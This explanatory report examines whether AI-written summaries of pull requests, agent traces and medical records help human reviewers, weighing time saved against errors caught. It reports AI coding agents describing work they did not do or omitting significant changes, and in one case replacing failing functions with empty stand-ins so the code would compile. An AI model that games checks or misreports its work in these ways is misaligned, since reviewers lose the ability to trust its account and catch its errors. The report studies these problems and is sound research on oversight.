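# AI-written summaries and explanations as aids to human review

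## What is review through an AI-written summary?

In review through an AI-written summary, a person accepts, rejects or corrects a piece of work after reading a shorter text that an AI system wrote about it. The work may be a change to a computer program, a long document, or the plan and actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The reviewer may then read all, some or none of the work itself.

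Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that logs customers out of its website too early. The agent edits 38 files and opens a *pull request*, a proposed code change that needs somebody's approval before it joins the main program. The pull request contains a *diff*, which is a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, and an English description, which the agent also wrote. The diff is about 2,000 lines long, and the description is eight sentences. According to the description, a faulty timer caused the early logouts, the timer now restarts whenever the customer clicks on something, and new tests cover expired sessions. An engineer with five other pull requests waiting has to approve this one or send it back. She can read the description in half a minute, but reading the diff would take her most of the afternoon.

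*Review* means examining work in order to accept, reject or correct it. The *source* is the full material under review, here the diff, and the description is a *summary*, a shorter text that stands in for the source. A *misstatement* is a claim in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support. For example, "new tests cover expired sessions" would be a misstatement if the diff contained no new tests. An *omission* is something in the source that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. There would be an omission if the agent, while working on the timer, had also lengthened every login session from one hour to thirty days and the eight sentences never mentioned it.

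*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compares the descriptions that five coding agents wrote for real pull requests with the code changes. The mismatches include "phantom changes", where the description claims work that the agent did not do, and "scope understated", where it leaves out significant changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports, however, that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits.

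*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source supports a summary's claims. It doesn't measure omissions, so a perfectly faithful description could still leave out the thirty-day sessions. The engineer can also find the false claim about tests more easily than the omission. A quick search of the diff would expose the claim, but nothing in the description points her towards the longer sessions.

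### More code than reviewers can read

Reviewers have always relied on descriptions written by human programmers, but the volume of pull requests is new. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers reached it in the tenth month. By then, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and total volume was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large. Each reviewer therefore faced about twice as many pull requests as before, and the median length had risen from 35 changed lines to 61.

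Across the company, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median human reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers have a fixed amount of careful attention to give.

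Another comparison in the same study suggests that reviewers were not simply approving AI code without scrutiny. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. These are correlations, since the company chose which pull requests to label. The total load on reviewers is the more likely problem. The company is unusual in having no limits on its spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

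Broader data roughly fit that reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that pull requests with detectable AI use were less likely to get a formal human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. By June 2026, the rate of comments had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on pull requests with AI use and to 46% on those without.

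None of these records shows what a reviewer read before clicking "approve", but interviews give some idea. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked. Several treated the plan the agent had drafted beforehand as an accurate guide to what it then did. One described glancing over the agent's closing summary of its changes and seeing that "it did the right thing based on what it said", which means judging the work by the agent's own account of it. Others were much stricter, and one approved every line of serious production code. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common either habit is, but they do show that some experienced engineers rely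 on the summary for a good part of their review.

### Three kinds of text

The AI-written text given to a reviewer may be an account by the system that did the work, an account by another model that has read the work, or an argument for a recommendation. Evidence about one kind of text does not necessarily apply to the others.

In the login example, the system that did the work also wrote the description. That system has information that the diff lacks, such as the instruction it received, the approaches it abandoned and the reason for an odd-looking line. But a misunderstanding, such as a misread instruction, can affect both the code and the description, and the two will still match.

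A summary can also be accurate and still hide a bad result. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used many parallel copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.) The resulting pull request added more than a million lines. At one stage he wanted every component to compile, which means that the code passes automatic checks and is converted into a form a computer can run. Claude began replacing the functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins. A summary reading "all components now compile" would have been accurate, but it would have omitted what a reviewer most needed to know, which is that some functions were now empty. Claude also added suspiciously long comments about its workarounds, until Sumner instructed the copies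 reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

A different model can write the summary instead, from the source alone. If it does not read the first system's account, it will not inherit that system's misunderstanding. Sumner applied this separation to reviewing rather than summarising. His reviewing copies of Claude received the diff without the reasoning behind it and were told to find what was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one that would have made the program free the same piece of memory twice. However, a summary written from the login diff alone can state that sessions now last thirty days, but not whether anybody asked for that. A second copy of the same model may also well miss the same things as the first.

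An *explanation* gives reasons for an AI system's answer, recommendation or change. For example, an automated reviewer might comment "safe to merge, because the change only affects the timer". This gives the engineer a verdict and an argument for it, but very little of what is in the diff. She now has to judge the argument, which is a different task from learning what the change contains. A separate line of experiments tests whether such reasons help people catch wrong answers or only make them more likely to agree. In practice, a text can be both a summary and an explanation, as in the many pull request descriptions that summarize the change in one sentence and defend it in the next.

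Sometimes the reviewer examines the agent's conduct as well as its finished product. The source is then the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps and any text it wrote about them. Traces are awkward sources because a summary should be faithful to its source, and part of a trace is the agent's commentary on its own work.

### Copied passages and new wording

Summaries can also be extractive or abstractive. An *extractive* summary copies passages from the source unchanged, while an *abstractive* one puts the content into new words. An extractive summary of a ninety-page contract might be a dozen of its sentences. Copying rules out most misstatements, but a sentence copied without its exception ("except as clause 14 provides") can still mislead badly. Copying also does nothing to prevent omissions.

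An abstractive summary can combine facts from distant pages and usually reads better, but each rewording can introduce an error. Descriptions of code changes are almost always abstractive because the source is in a programming language and the reader wants English.

New wording also makes it harder for the reader to find the matching passage in the original. One remedy is to link each claim to a *source span*, the exact passage in the source. The reviewer can then follow links instead of searching when doing a *spot check*, which compares a sample of the summary's claims with the source. A spot check covers only what the summary contains, so in the login example it could expose the missing tests but would miss the longer sessions.

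*Hierarchical summarisation* condenses a very long source by summarising its parts, then summarising those summaries, until one text remains. In 2021, before today's agents existed, OpenAI researchers had a model summarise whole books this way, partly to study how people could supervise AI on work too long for them to check directly.

### Time, catch rate and confidence

Whether the eight sentences help the engineer depends on which of three outcomes one measures. The first is time, from when she opens the pull request to when she decides, including any time she spends going back to the diff. The second is her *catch rate*, the share of the errors present that she finds. If the change contains five errors and she finds three, her catch rate is 60%. The third is her confidence that her decision is right, which researchers usually measure by asking.

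Review time, errors found and the reviewer's confidence can change independently. Without the description, she might spend two hours, find three of the five errors and feel uneasy about the result. With it, she might spend twenty minutes, find two and feel certain. A manager who looked only at the hundred minutes saved would miss that she had found fewer errors and was more confident in the result.

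Confidence is the outcome people most easily mistake for another. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. They were writing code rather than reviewing it, so the result applies only loosely to review, but it shows that confidence can rise while performance falls.

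Reviewers' statements about their own caution also need careful interpretation. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-authored pull requests than for human-authored ones. He and colleagues' records show that written comments became rarer. These findings may both be true, since a reviewer can run the code privately and leave no comment, but neither measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

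Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with. As the nearest substitutes, He and colleagues measured how often developers reversed a change after merging it and how often they followed it with a fix. Both rates stayed flat. This is mildly reassuring, but developers reverse a change only after somebody notices the damage, and He and colleagues warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Researchers who want an actual catch rate plant a set number of known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the review material and count how many the reviewers find.

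*Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong output. *Under-reliance* is rejecting sound output, which wastes the work and the time of whoever has to redo it. A perfect catch rate can mean very little, because a reviewer who rejects everything also catches every error. An experiment that measures appropriate reliance therefore has to include sound changes as well as faulty ones.

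## When can a summary save a reviewer time without costing caught errors?

Simple arithmetic can show which quantities determine whether the time a summary saves is worth the errors it causes reviewers to miss. The model below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are round guesses rather than measurements.

An engineer can review a pull request by reading all of it, or by reading a summary first and then part of the source.

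| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Time to read the whole source | 60 minutes |
| *d* | Share of the errors she catches in whatever source she reads | 0.7 |
| *c* | Time to read the summary, as a fraction of *T* | 0.1 |
| *v* | Fraction of the source she reopens, at random | 0.2 |
| *h* | Overhead: how many times longer a reopened passage takes than it would in a straight read | 1.5 |
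| *s* | Probability that an error leaves a trace in the summary | 0.6 |
| *e* | Probability that she notices the trace | 0.5 |

A trace is anything in the summary that could make a careful reader suspicious. In the login example, the summary would contain a trace if it mentioned thirty-day sessions, but not if it omitted the change. The overhead comes from the reviewer having to find each passage and work out its context.

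Reading the summary takes *cT* minutes and reopening takes *vhT*, so the reviewer saves time when *c* + *vh* is below 1. Here the sum is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so she spends 24 minutes.

It is easy to end up above 1. A reviewer who reads the summary and then the whole source has added to her work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem in a randomised trial at Meta. Reviewers who saw AI-written patches alongside the code spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt obliged to check the patches too. The slowdown went away when Meta collapsed the patches by default for reviewers. A patch isn't a summary, but it is also extra text that a conscientious reviewer will read.

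The reviewer notices an error through the summary with probability *se* = 0.3. If she doesn't, she finds it in the part of the source she reopens with probability *vd* = 0.14. Her catch rate is therefore *se* + (1 − *se*)*vd* = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.14, or about 40%. This assumes independence, meaning that an error with no trace in the summary is no harder than any other to find in the source. That assumption is probably optimistic, since the summariser and the reader may well both miss a subtle error.

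With the summary, the reviewer spends 24 minutes and catches 40% of the errors. If she read the full source, she would spend 60 minutes and catch 70%. She could get back to 70% by reopening about 82% of the source, but the whole review would then take about 80 minutes. To match full reading while reopening only a fifth of the source, she would need *se* to be about 0.65, for example if 90% of errors left a trace and she noticed 72% of the traces.

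### The same 24 minutes without the summary

If the engineer has only 24 minutes, though, the right comparison may be with partial reading. Without a summary, she could read a random 40% of the source at normal speed and catch 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the errors. With the summary she catches 40%, though that is still less than the 70% she would catch by reading everything.

To find the break-even, set the two equal-time catch rates equal. Direct reading covers a fraction *c* + *vh* of the source, so the condition is

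*se* + (1 − *se*)*vd* = (*c* + *vh*)*d*

Collecting the terms in *se* gives

*se* = *d*(*c* + *vh* − *v*) / (1 − *vd*) = 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.86 ≈ 0.163

If *e* is 0.5, the summary is worth reading first when *s* is at least about 0.33, meaning that about a third of the errors leave a trace in it. Only the product of *s* and *e* matters, so an inattentive reader needs a summary in which more of the errors leave a trace. If she notices one trace in four, *s* has to be at least about 0.65.

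The answer also depends on how much time the reviewer has. In the table, only her total time varies, and she spends whatever is left after reading the summary on reopening.

| Minutes available | Catch rate, summary then reopening | Catch rate, source only |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 7% |
| 24 | 40% | 28% |
| 43 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 59% | 70% |

If she has more than about 43 minutes, she does better to skip the summary and read from the start. The summary lets her find a fixed 30% of the errors quickly, but she spends every later minute reopening the summarized material, and the overhead makes that less efficient than reading straight through.

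A large US government evaluation in 1998 found the same order. In *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999), professional information analysts judged whether news documents were relevant to a given topic. They saw some documents in full, some as machine-made summaries and some as only the opening tenth of the text. They took an average of 59 seconds with the full text, 20 with a summary a tenth as long, and 23 with the opening tenth. Calculated from the published counts, they recognised 59% of the relevant documents from the full text, 44% from the short summary and 31% from the opening. The difference in time between the short summary and the opening was not statistically significant, so comparing those two is close to an equal-time test.

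Longer summaries, averaging 17% of the original length, did better still. They took 33 seconds, and their loss of accuracy against full text was not statistically significant. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* page takes this as definitive proof that summaries work for judging relevance. That seems fair, but relevance is easier to judge from a summary than many other things reviewers check. A document about prison overcrowding mentions prisons throughout, so almost any summary will reflect the topic. A summary could easily omit a wrong condition that appears only on line 1,140 of a diff. The evaluation also suggests that *c* = 0.1 is optimistic for short material, because a summary a tenth as long still took a third of the time.

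### What the reviewer would otherwise have done

Whether a summary helps depends on what it replaces. At the company He and colleagues studied, 32% of pull requests received no human review. For those, a six-minute review that used a summary and caught 30% of errors would be a clear improvement. For an engineer who approves every line of production code, replacing her usual hour of review with those six minutes could be disastrous.

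*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 71% of developers agreed that their reviewing is shifting towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design. If they are right, line-by-line reading is already becoming the wrong baseline for judging summaries on many teams.

Even full reading varies widely in how many defects it catches. Boehm and Basili (2001) report in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that peer review catches between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%, so 0.7 is plausible but on the high side. Speed seems to account for some of the variation. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, gives industrial records from a firm where peer inspection covered 64 lines an hour and found about 65% of the defects present, while programmers' reviews of their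 own code covered 332 lines an hour and found about 25%. Speed can't explain the whole difference, because these are different activities and people tend to miss their own mistakes. Still, an engineer who reviewed the 2,000-line login diff in a four-hour afternoon would be reading 500 lines an hour, and it would be rash to assume she would catch 70% of the defects.

Skimming matters for the equal-time comparison too, because a fast skim of the source is much more effective than the simple model allows. The 28% figure assumes that she reads 40% of the source properly and ignores the rest, whereas most people in a hurry would skim all of it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance that an error remains unfound decays exponentially with time. If 60 minutes finds 70% of errors under that rule, 24 minutes finds about 38%, and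 the summary's lead shrinks from 12 points to about 2. Whether human reviewers follow that curve is an open question, and Lijo's own test of it used AI reviewers.

The reviewer also decides how much to reopen, and a reassuring summary may make her reopen less. If *v* drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the review takes 10.5 minutes instead of 24 and the catch rate falls to about 32%. Lijo had an AI model check drafts of financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told it that the error rate was 3%, it looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with errors, compared with none when he told it the true rate. People may behave differently, but the mechanism only requires that reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors.

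### Where the errors are

In the model, errors are spread evenly and the engineer reopens passages at random. Neither assumption is realistic. Boehm and Basili report that 60% to 90% of defects are typically in 20% of a program's modules, and that about half the modules have none.

Suppose the summary leads the reviewer to the right fifth of the source, which contains 80% of the errors. Her catch rate becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 69%, still in 24 minutes. That is practically the same catch rate as full reading. But most of the gain comes from knowing where to look. If she already knew the right fifth, she could ignore the summary, read that part in 12 minutes (18 with the overhead) and catch 56%.

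Where reviewers look depends partly on the order in which files are listed. Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, and Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite an experiment with 106 participants in which a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. Their own analysis of 330,343 pull requests found that each additional file lowered the odds of any given file getting a comment by about 8.7%. The effect on later bugs was modest, with 56.7% of files in first position later involved in bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. A summary that directed reviewers to the right file could improve on alphabetical order.

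Current tools are not very good at saving reviewers time without causing them to miss errors. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that ranks the regions of a change most in need of human attention. In a test on 208 changes with known problems, at least one of the system's top five regions contained a real defect 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. The true rate may be higher, because the test counted only defects that a human reviewer had commented on. Even so, an engineer who read only the highlighted regions would usually have missed the known problem.

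Reviewers might also use an AI tool's stated confidence to decide what to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran AI models on six kinds of financial document work. When the tools had to cite a source and state their confidence for each item, a reviewer could check the least confident items first and leave about half the output unchecked, usually while keeping the remaining errors within 1%. For summaries of real fund filings, however, stated confidence barely separated right claims from wrong ones, with a score of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

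A summary that points to the wrong places can do harm, because people follow it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers small programs with seeded errors. Those who started from an AI-written review mostly commented on the places it pointed to. Even developers whose review correctly listed every seeded error saved no time compared with those working unaided, because they had to check each comment against the code. If a summary points the engineer to a fifth of the source that holds only 5% of the errors, her catch rate drops to about 32%, barely better than if she reopened nothing.

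It is safer to follow the pointers and also do some independent reading. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for checks on US food-benefit cases. Assuming ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, reviewing only the categories with the highest known risk cost a median of 2.8 times as much as combining that review with AI flags. The ratio won't transfer to code review, which is a different job from the one simulated, where each flag takes about five minutes to check.

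### Errors that cost more than others

A catch rate counts every error equally, however long it takes to put right. Lijo proposes accounting for that time with the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved divided by the extra errors let through. In the example, the summary saves 36 minutes per review and lowers the catch rate by 30 percentage points. If one pull request in five contains a single error that matters, a hundred reviews save 3,600 minutes and let through about six more errors. The summary then saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than about 600 minutes, or ten hours, to put right. A misaligned button would easily take less than that, but thirty-day login sessions on a banking site would probably take more.

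The average value of *s* can mislead because some errors do far more damage than others. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. The value of *s* for serious errors therefore matters most, and it may be much lower than the average. Suppose 60% of all errors leave a trace in the summary but only 20% of the serious ones do, perhaps because they are in side changes that seemed too minor to mention. The engineer who starts with the summary then catches about 23% of the serious errors in her 24 minutes. If she had spent those minutes reading a random 40% of the diff, she would have caught 28% of them, though she would have found fewer errors in total.

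## Do AI-written descriptions speed up code review?

Pull requests with AI-written descriptions have tended to close sooner than others, but it is unclear how much of the difference the descriptions caused. There is less evidence on how long reviewers spend reading, and very little on how many defects they catch.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "review time" to mean quite different things. Suppose the agent opens the login pull request at 4 p.m., and the engineer starts reading it at 10 the next morning and approves it 40 minutes later. The pull request was open for 18 hours and 40 minutes, but she spent only 40 minutes reviewing it. A description that halved her reading time would shorten the time open by less than 2%. A description that persuaded her to review it before going home could cut the time open by most of a day without reducing her reading time.

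### Time from opening to closing

The early evidence concerns the longer of these two times. In *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions*, Xiao, Hata and colleagues (2024) studied GitHub's Copilot for Pull Requests. From March 2023, developers on projects that GitHub had admitted from a waiting list could type a tag into a description, and a bot would replace it with text from OpenAI's model GPT-4. The tags included ones for a short summary, a poem, and a list of changes with links to the code.

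The comparison covered 18,256 pull requests with generated text and 54,188 without it, from largely the same projects over the same five months or so. Maintainers merged 84% of the first group and 71% of the second. After statistical adjustment, the pull requests with generated text closed 19.3 hours sooner on average and were 1.57 times as likely to end in a merge. (The 1.57 is presumably a ratio of odds, since 1.57 times 71% is more than 100%.)

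Nineteen hours is far longer than anybody spends reading a typical pull request, so most of the difference must be waiting time. It is also hard to know whether the AI-written descriptions caused the difference. The adjustment estimates how likely each pull request was to use the tool and gives more weight to the unlikely cases, which makes the two groups similar only in the characteristics the researchers recorded. Developers who try a new tool in its first months may also answer comments quickly, and they may have generated descriptions mainly for changes that were ready to merge.

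In that study, people submitted the pull requests, and the AI only helped describe them. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had created, including the descriptions. They counted the headings, list items, code blocks, emojis and polite phrases in each description and compared the agents' styles with what happened afterwards.

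| Agent | Style of description | Share merged | Median time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Many headings and lists | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | Mostly plain text, polite | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | Long, with emojis | 59.0% | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Devin | Few headings or lists | 53.8% | 8 hours 55 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | Long, with many code blocks | 43.0% | 13 hours |

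Watanabe and colleagues report that more structured descriptions are associated with faster responses and completion, but the table only weakly supports this. Only Codex used headings and lists heavily, and Cursor, which wrote mostly plain prose, came second on both measures. With only five agents, one unusual agent can produce the whole association.

Codex's changes were also smaller and came in fewer commits (the separately saved steps of a change), and the researchers warn that simpler changes or better code may explain the speed. In the median time of about a minute, a reviewer could read the description but hardly the code as well. It seems more likely that many of these developers had looked at the code before the pull request existed, or did not intend to look at it.

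If clear headings helped reviewers get started, they should shorten the time to the first comment. But among the 7,408 pull requests that received a comment, the choice of agent accounted for only about 2% of the variation in that time, compared with about a third of the variation in time to closing.

A more basic problem is that often no person visibly reviewed the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same public dataset. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of them and reviews only by AI agents on about another 23%, which leaves 15.9% with any visible human participation. Maintainers may well have read some of the others and approved them without comment, as Duma and colleagues point out. But the median closing time for agents' pull requests is at best a loose measure of human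 review when so many of them show no sign of it.

Bad descriptions may slow review. Gong and colleagues found that pull requests whose descriptions do not match the code take longer to merge and are less likely to be accepted. This is again a correlation, and an agent that misunderstood its task may produce both a bad description and bad code.

### Time spent reading

Meta's two randomised trials of AI-written patches, from late 2024, come closer to measuring the reviewer's own time. When a reviewer asked for a change in a comment, a model wrote a patch to make it. In the first trial, both the reviewer and the author could see the patch.

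*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports three times for each change: how long it was waiting for review or under review, how long reviewers actively spent looking at it, and how long it took from publication to closing. In the first trial, time in review rose by 5.5%. Time spent looking rose by 6.7% according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 5.5% for this too. Time from publication to closing rose by 3.0%, which was not statistically significant.

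The slowdown was clear in reading time but uncertain in the time from opening to closing, the measure Xiao and colleagues used. If a large randomised trial can miss an effect on that measure, a historical comparison of pull requests could easily miss one too, or pick up a difference in waiting time unrelated to reading.

Reviews took longer when Meta's tool displayed more suggestions, even if reviewers viewed them without responding. Authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they were shown, so reviewers probably spent much of the extra time on code that nobody used. In the second trial, with the patches collapsed for reviewers, none of the three time measures rose significantly. Authors applied patches at about the same rate as before, so hiding them from reviewers seems not to have disadvantaged authors. It may have lowered code quality if reviewers had been catching bad patches,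 but Meta did not measure defects.

These results don't apply directly to descriptions. A reviewer has good reason to check a patch because it may end up in the program, whereas a description can help her understand the code she is about to read.

A smaller experiment varied the amount of AI-written text while keeping the code the same. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recruited 34 people online who knew Python, about half of them working developers. Each person judged nine real pull requests from an open-source collection of standard algorithms, each changing fewer than 55 lines. OpenAI's GPT-4o had already reviewed them all. For three of the nine, participants saw only the model's verdict, "accept" or "reject". For another three, they also saw a list of review comments giving the reasons. For the remaining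 three, the tool added detailed explanations that appeared when participants moved the cursor over highlighted code.

Reviewers spent an average of 164 seconds per pull request with the verdict alone, 148 with the comments and 166 with everything. The differences were not statistically significant, but individual times ranged from 11 seconds to 19 minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten or twenty seconds. It also had no condition without AI, so it couldn't show whether any of these conditions was faster than reviewing unaided.

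The comments averaged 320 words, which takes about 80 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. That is more than half the average time people spent on a pull request with comments, yet they took no longer than people who had only a verdict. They must have skimmed the comments or spent less time on the code, and quite possibly both. The detailed explanations averaged another 473 words. Reading the comments and explanations in full would take about 200 seconds, longer than the average participant spent on the entire task.

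Review time alone doesn't show whether a reviewer understood the code sooner because of the comments or read the comments instead of the code. To find out, an experiment would also need to record where reviewers looked. Gao and colleagues suggest eye-tracking for future work.

### What reviewers say they do with the description

Experienced reviewers say they spend less of their time on the description when they think an AI wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners to rank eight review activities by how much time they took, once for human-authored pull requests and once for AI-authored ones. Understanding the intent from the description ranked first for human-authored changes and fourth for AI-authored ones. Running the code locally rose from seventh to fifth, and checking tests and the surrounding code also ranked higher for AI-authored changes.

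Respondents also gave different reasons for approving human-authored and AI-authored changes. For human-authored changes, 41.0% said tests covering the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, and 28.5% said being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves did. For AI-authored changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning and 23.8% chose tests. The share who relied mainly on an explanation was 15.9% for human-authored changes and 8.8% for AI-authored ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

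This fits with the stricter standard of evidence that most of them reported for AI-authored changes, and it limits how much time a description could save them. A reviewer who insists on working through the critical cases has to read at least the code for those cases. A good description might help her find that code faster, but otherwise it only adds to her reading.

Even a very good description would also leave some of the delay. Rahman and colleagues asked what people do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in the time available. The share who said they would block approval until somebody had resolved the question was 19.4% for human-authored changes and 43.9% for AI-authored ones.

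The respondents did want certain things in writing before they started reviewing. Asked what would most help them review efficiently, 47.7% chose a clear statement of intent and constraints for AI-authored changes, compared with 70.3% for human-authored ones. More respondents chose a summary of which parts were AI-generated and which were edited by hand when the change was AI-authored (35.6%, compared with 11.7%). The same was true of a statement from somebody who could explain and maintain the change (33.9%, compared with 16.3%). An agent could draft the statement of intent, but it can't supply a person who understands the change, and an eight-sentence description of the login fix would not replace that person.

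These findings are self-reported, and a ranking can't show that anyone spends more time in total, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the sample came from developers who had posted review comments on public projects, so its reviewers may well be more careful than average. The findings are also hard to reconcile with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which some experienced developers judged an agent's work largely by the agent's own account of it. Perhaps the same people do both, depending on how much they care about the code.

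### Defects caught

Written comments can provide evidence that reviewers evaluate the code. Duma and colleagues classified 64.5% of 11,118 human comments on agents' pull requests as human review, 28.4% as instructions to an AI agent, and 7.1% as commands to automated systems, such as a request to rerun the tests.

That last group is less reassuring than it sounds, because it includes everything the other two categories did not pick up. A remark such as "thanks" or "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review alongside a detailed criticism of the design. The researchers tried to separate the substantive comments from the rest, but the people labelling them disagreed too often. The categories also miss some human review. A comment telling Copilot to fix the check for expired sessions would count as an instruction, even though its author must have read the code closely enough to find the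 fault.

In projects with both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests, people visibly took part in about the same share of each (30.1% and 30.8%, respectively). But instructions to agents made up 25.9% of their comments on agents' pull requests and only 1.6% of those on human-authored ones. A team that counted comments to check whether its people were still reviewing would miss this difference. The study did not assess the quality of the code or the reviews, so it doesn't show how many bugs reviewers found.

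In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, participants had to accept or reject every change. They followed the model's verdict 67% of the time when they saw only the verdict, 89% with the comments and 77% with the full explanations. Their trust in the tool, rated on a questionnaire, was instead highest with the full explanations, averaging 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.77 with the comments and 3.41 with the verdict alone.

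Only two of these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People agreed more often when they had comments than when they had only a verdict, and they trusted full explanations more than a verdict alone. The apparent fall in agreement from 89% to 77% was not significant. A programming mistake also made some sets of pull requests more likely to appear with particular amounts of explanation, so part of the differences could be due to the code people saw.

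The larger problem is that the score measures agreement, and all nine of the model's verdicts matched the project maintainers' decisions, which the study treated as correct. A participant who agreed with every verdict without opening a diff would therefore have scored 100%. The comments may have raised agreement by pointing out real faults in the code or just by sounding convincing, and the result would be the same either way because participants had no bad advice to reject.

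Scoring reviewers by their agreement with the maintainers can penalize careful review, as one participant's answer shows. The model had recommended rejecting a change, with full explanations. The participant found the argument plausible but thought it contradicted the verdict, and accepted the change. Reviewers should check whether a conclusion follows from its reasons, but here doing so led the participant to disagree with the maintainers, which lowered the agreement score. All of the written answers that expressed doubt about the model's reasoning came from people who had the full explanations, so more detail may give reviewers more to object to, though their objections may not be right.

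Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment in which some recommendations at each level of explanation are deliberately wrong. This could measure how often people catch the errors, and it would be better to use code that is harder than short textbook algorithms. In an experiment with 385 developers cited by Rahman and colleagues, people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

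## Do AI summaries speed up the reading of long documents?

AI summaries have shortened some reading tasks in medicine, where most of the measurements come from, but they often save less time than clinicians believe. Few studies also test whether people who read a summary still reach the right decision.

In *chart review*, a clinician reads a patient's record before deciding what to do. The record may contain hundreds of notes by different people, and some notes repeat or contradict others. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians spent an average of 24 minutes on each complex case, with a range of 9 to 57 minutes.

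Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, compared GPT-4 with general practitioners (GPs) in England. Seven GPs wrote 70 simulated patient records, each covering ten consultations. For every record, GPT-4 and a GP who had not written it each wrote a summary of about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. The GPs took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds just to read a record, most of a standard ten-minute appointment. GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds to produce its summary.

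Three other GPs then rated both summaries against the full record, without being told who wrote them. The GPs' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 7.00. GPT-4's summaries were less likely to omit important information but contained more padding. The raters agreed that nothing was superfluous in 92% of ratings of the GPs' summaries, compared with 41% for GPT-4's. They correctly guessed who wrote the summaries 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores.

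The ratings cover only the summaries, not decisions made with them. The two times are also for different tasks. A fair comparison would set the seven minutes against the time a GP needs to read and check the AI summary, which nobody measured.

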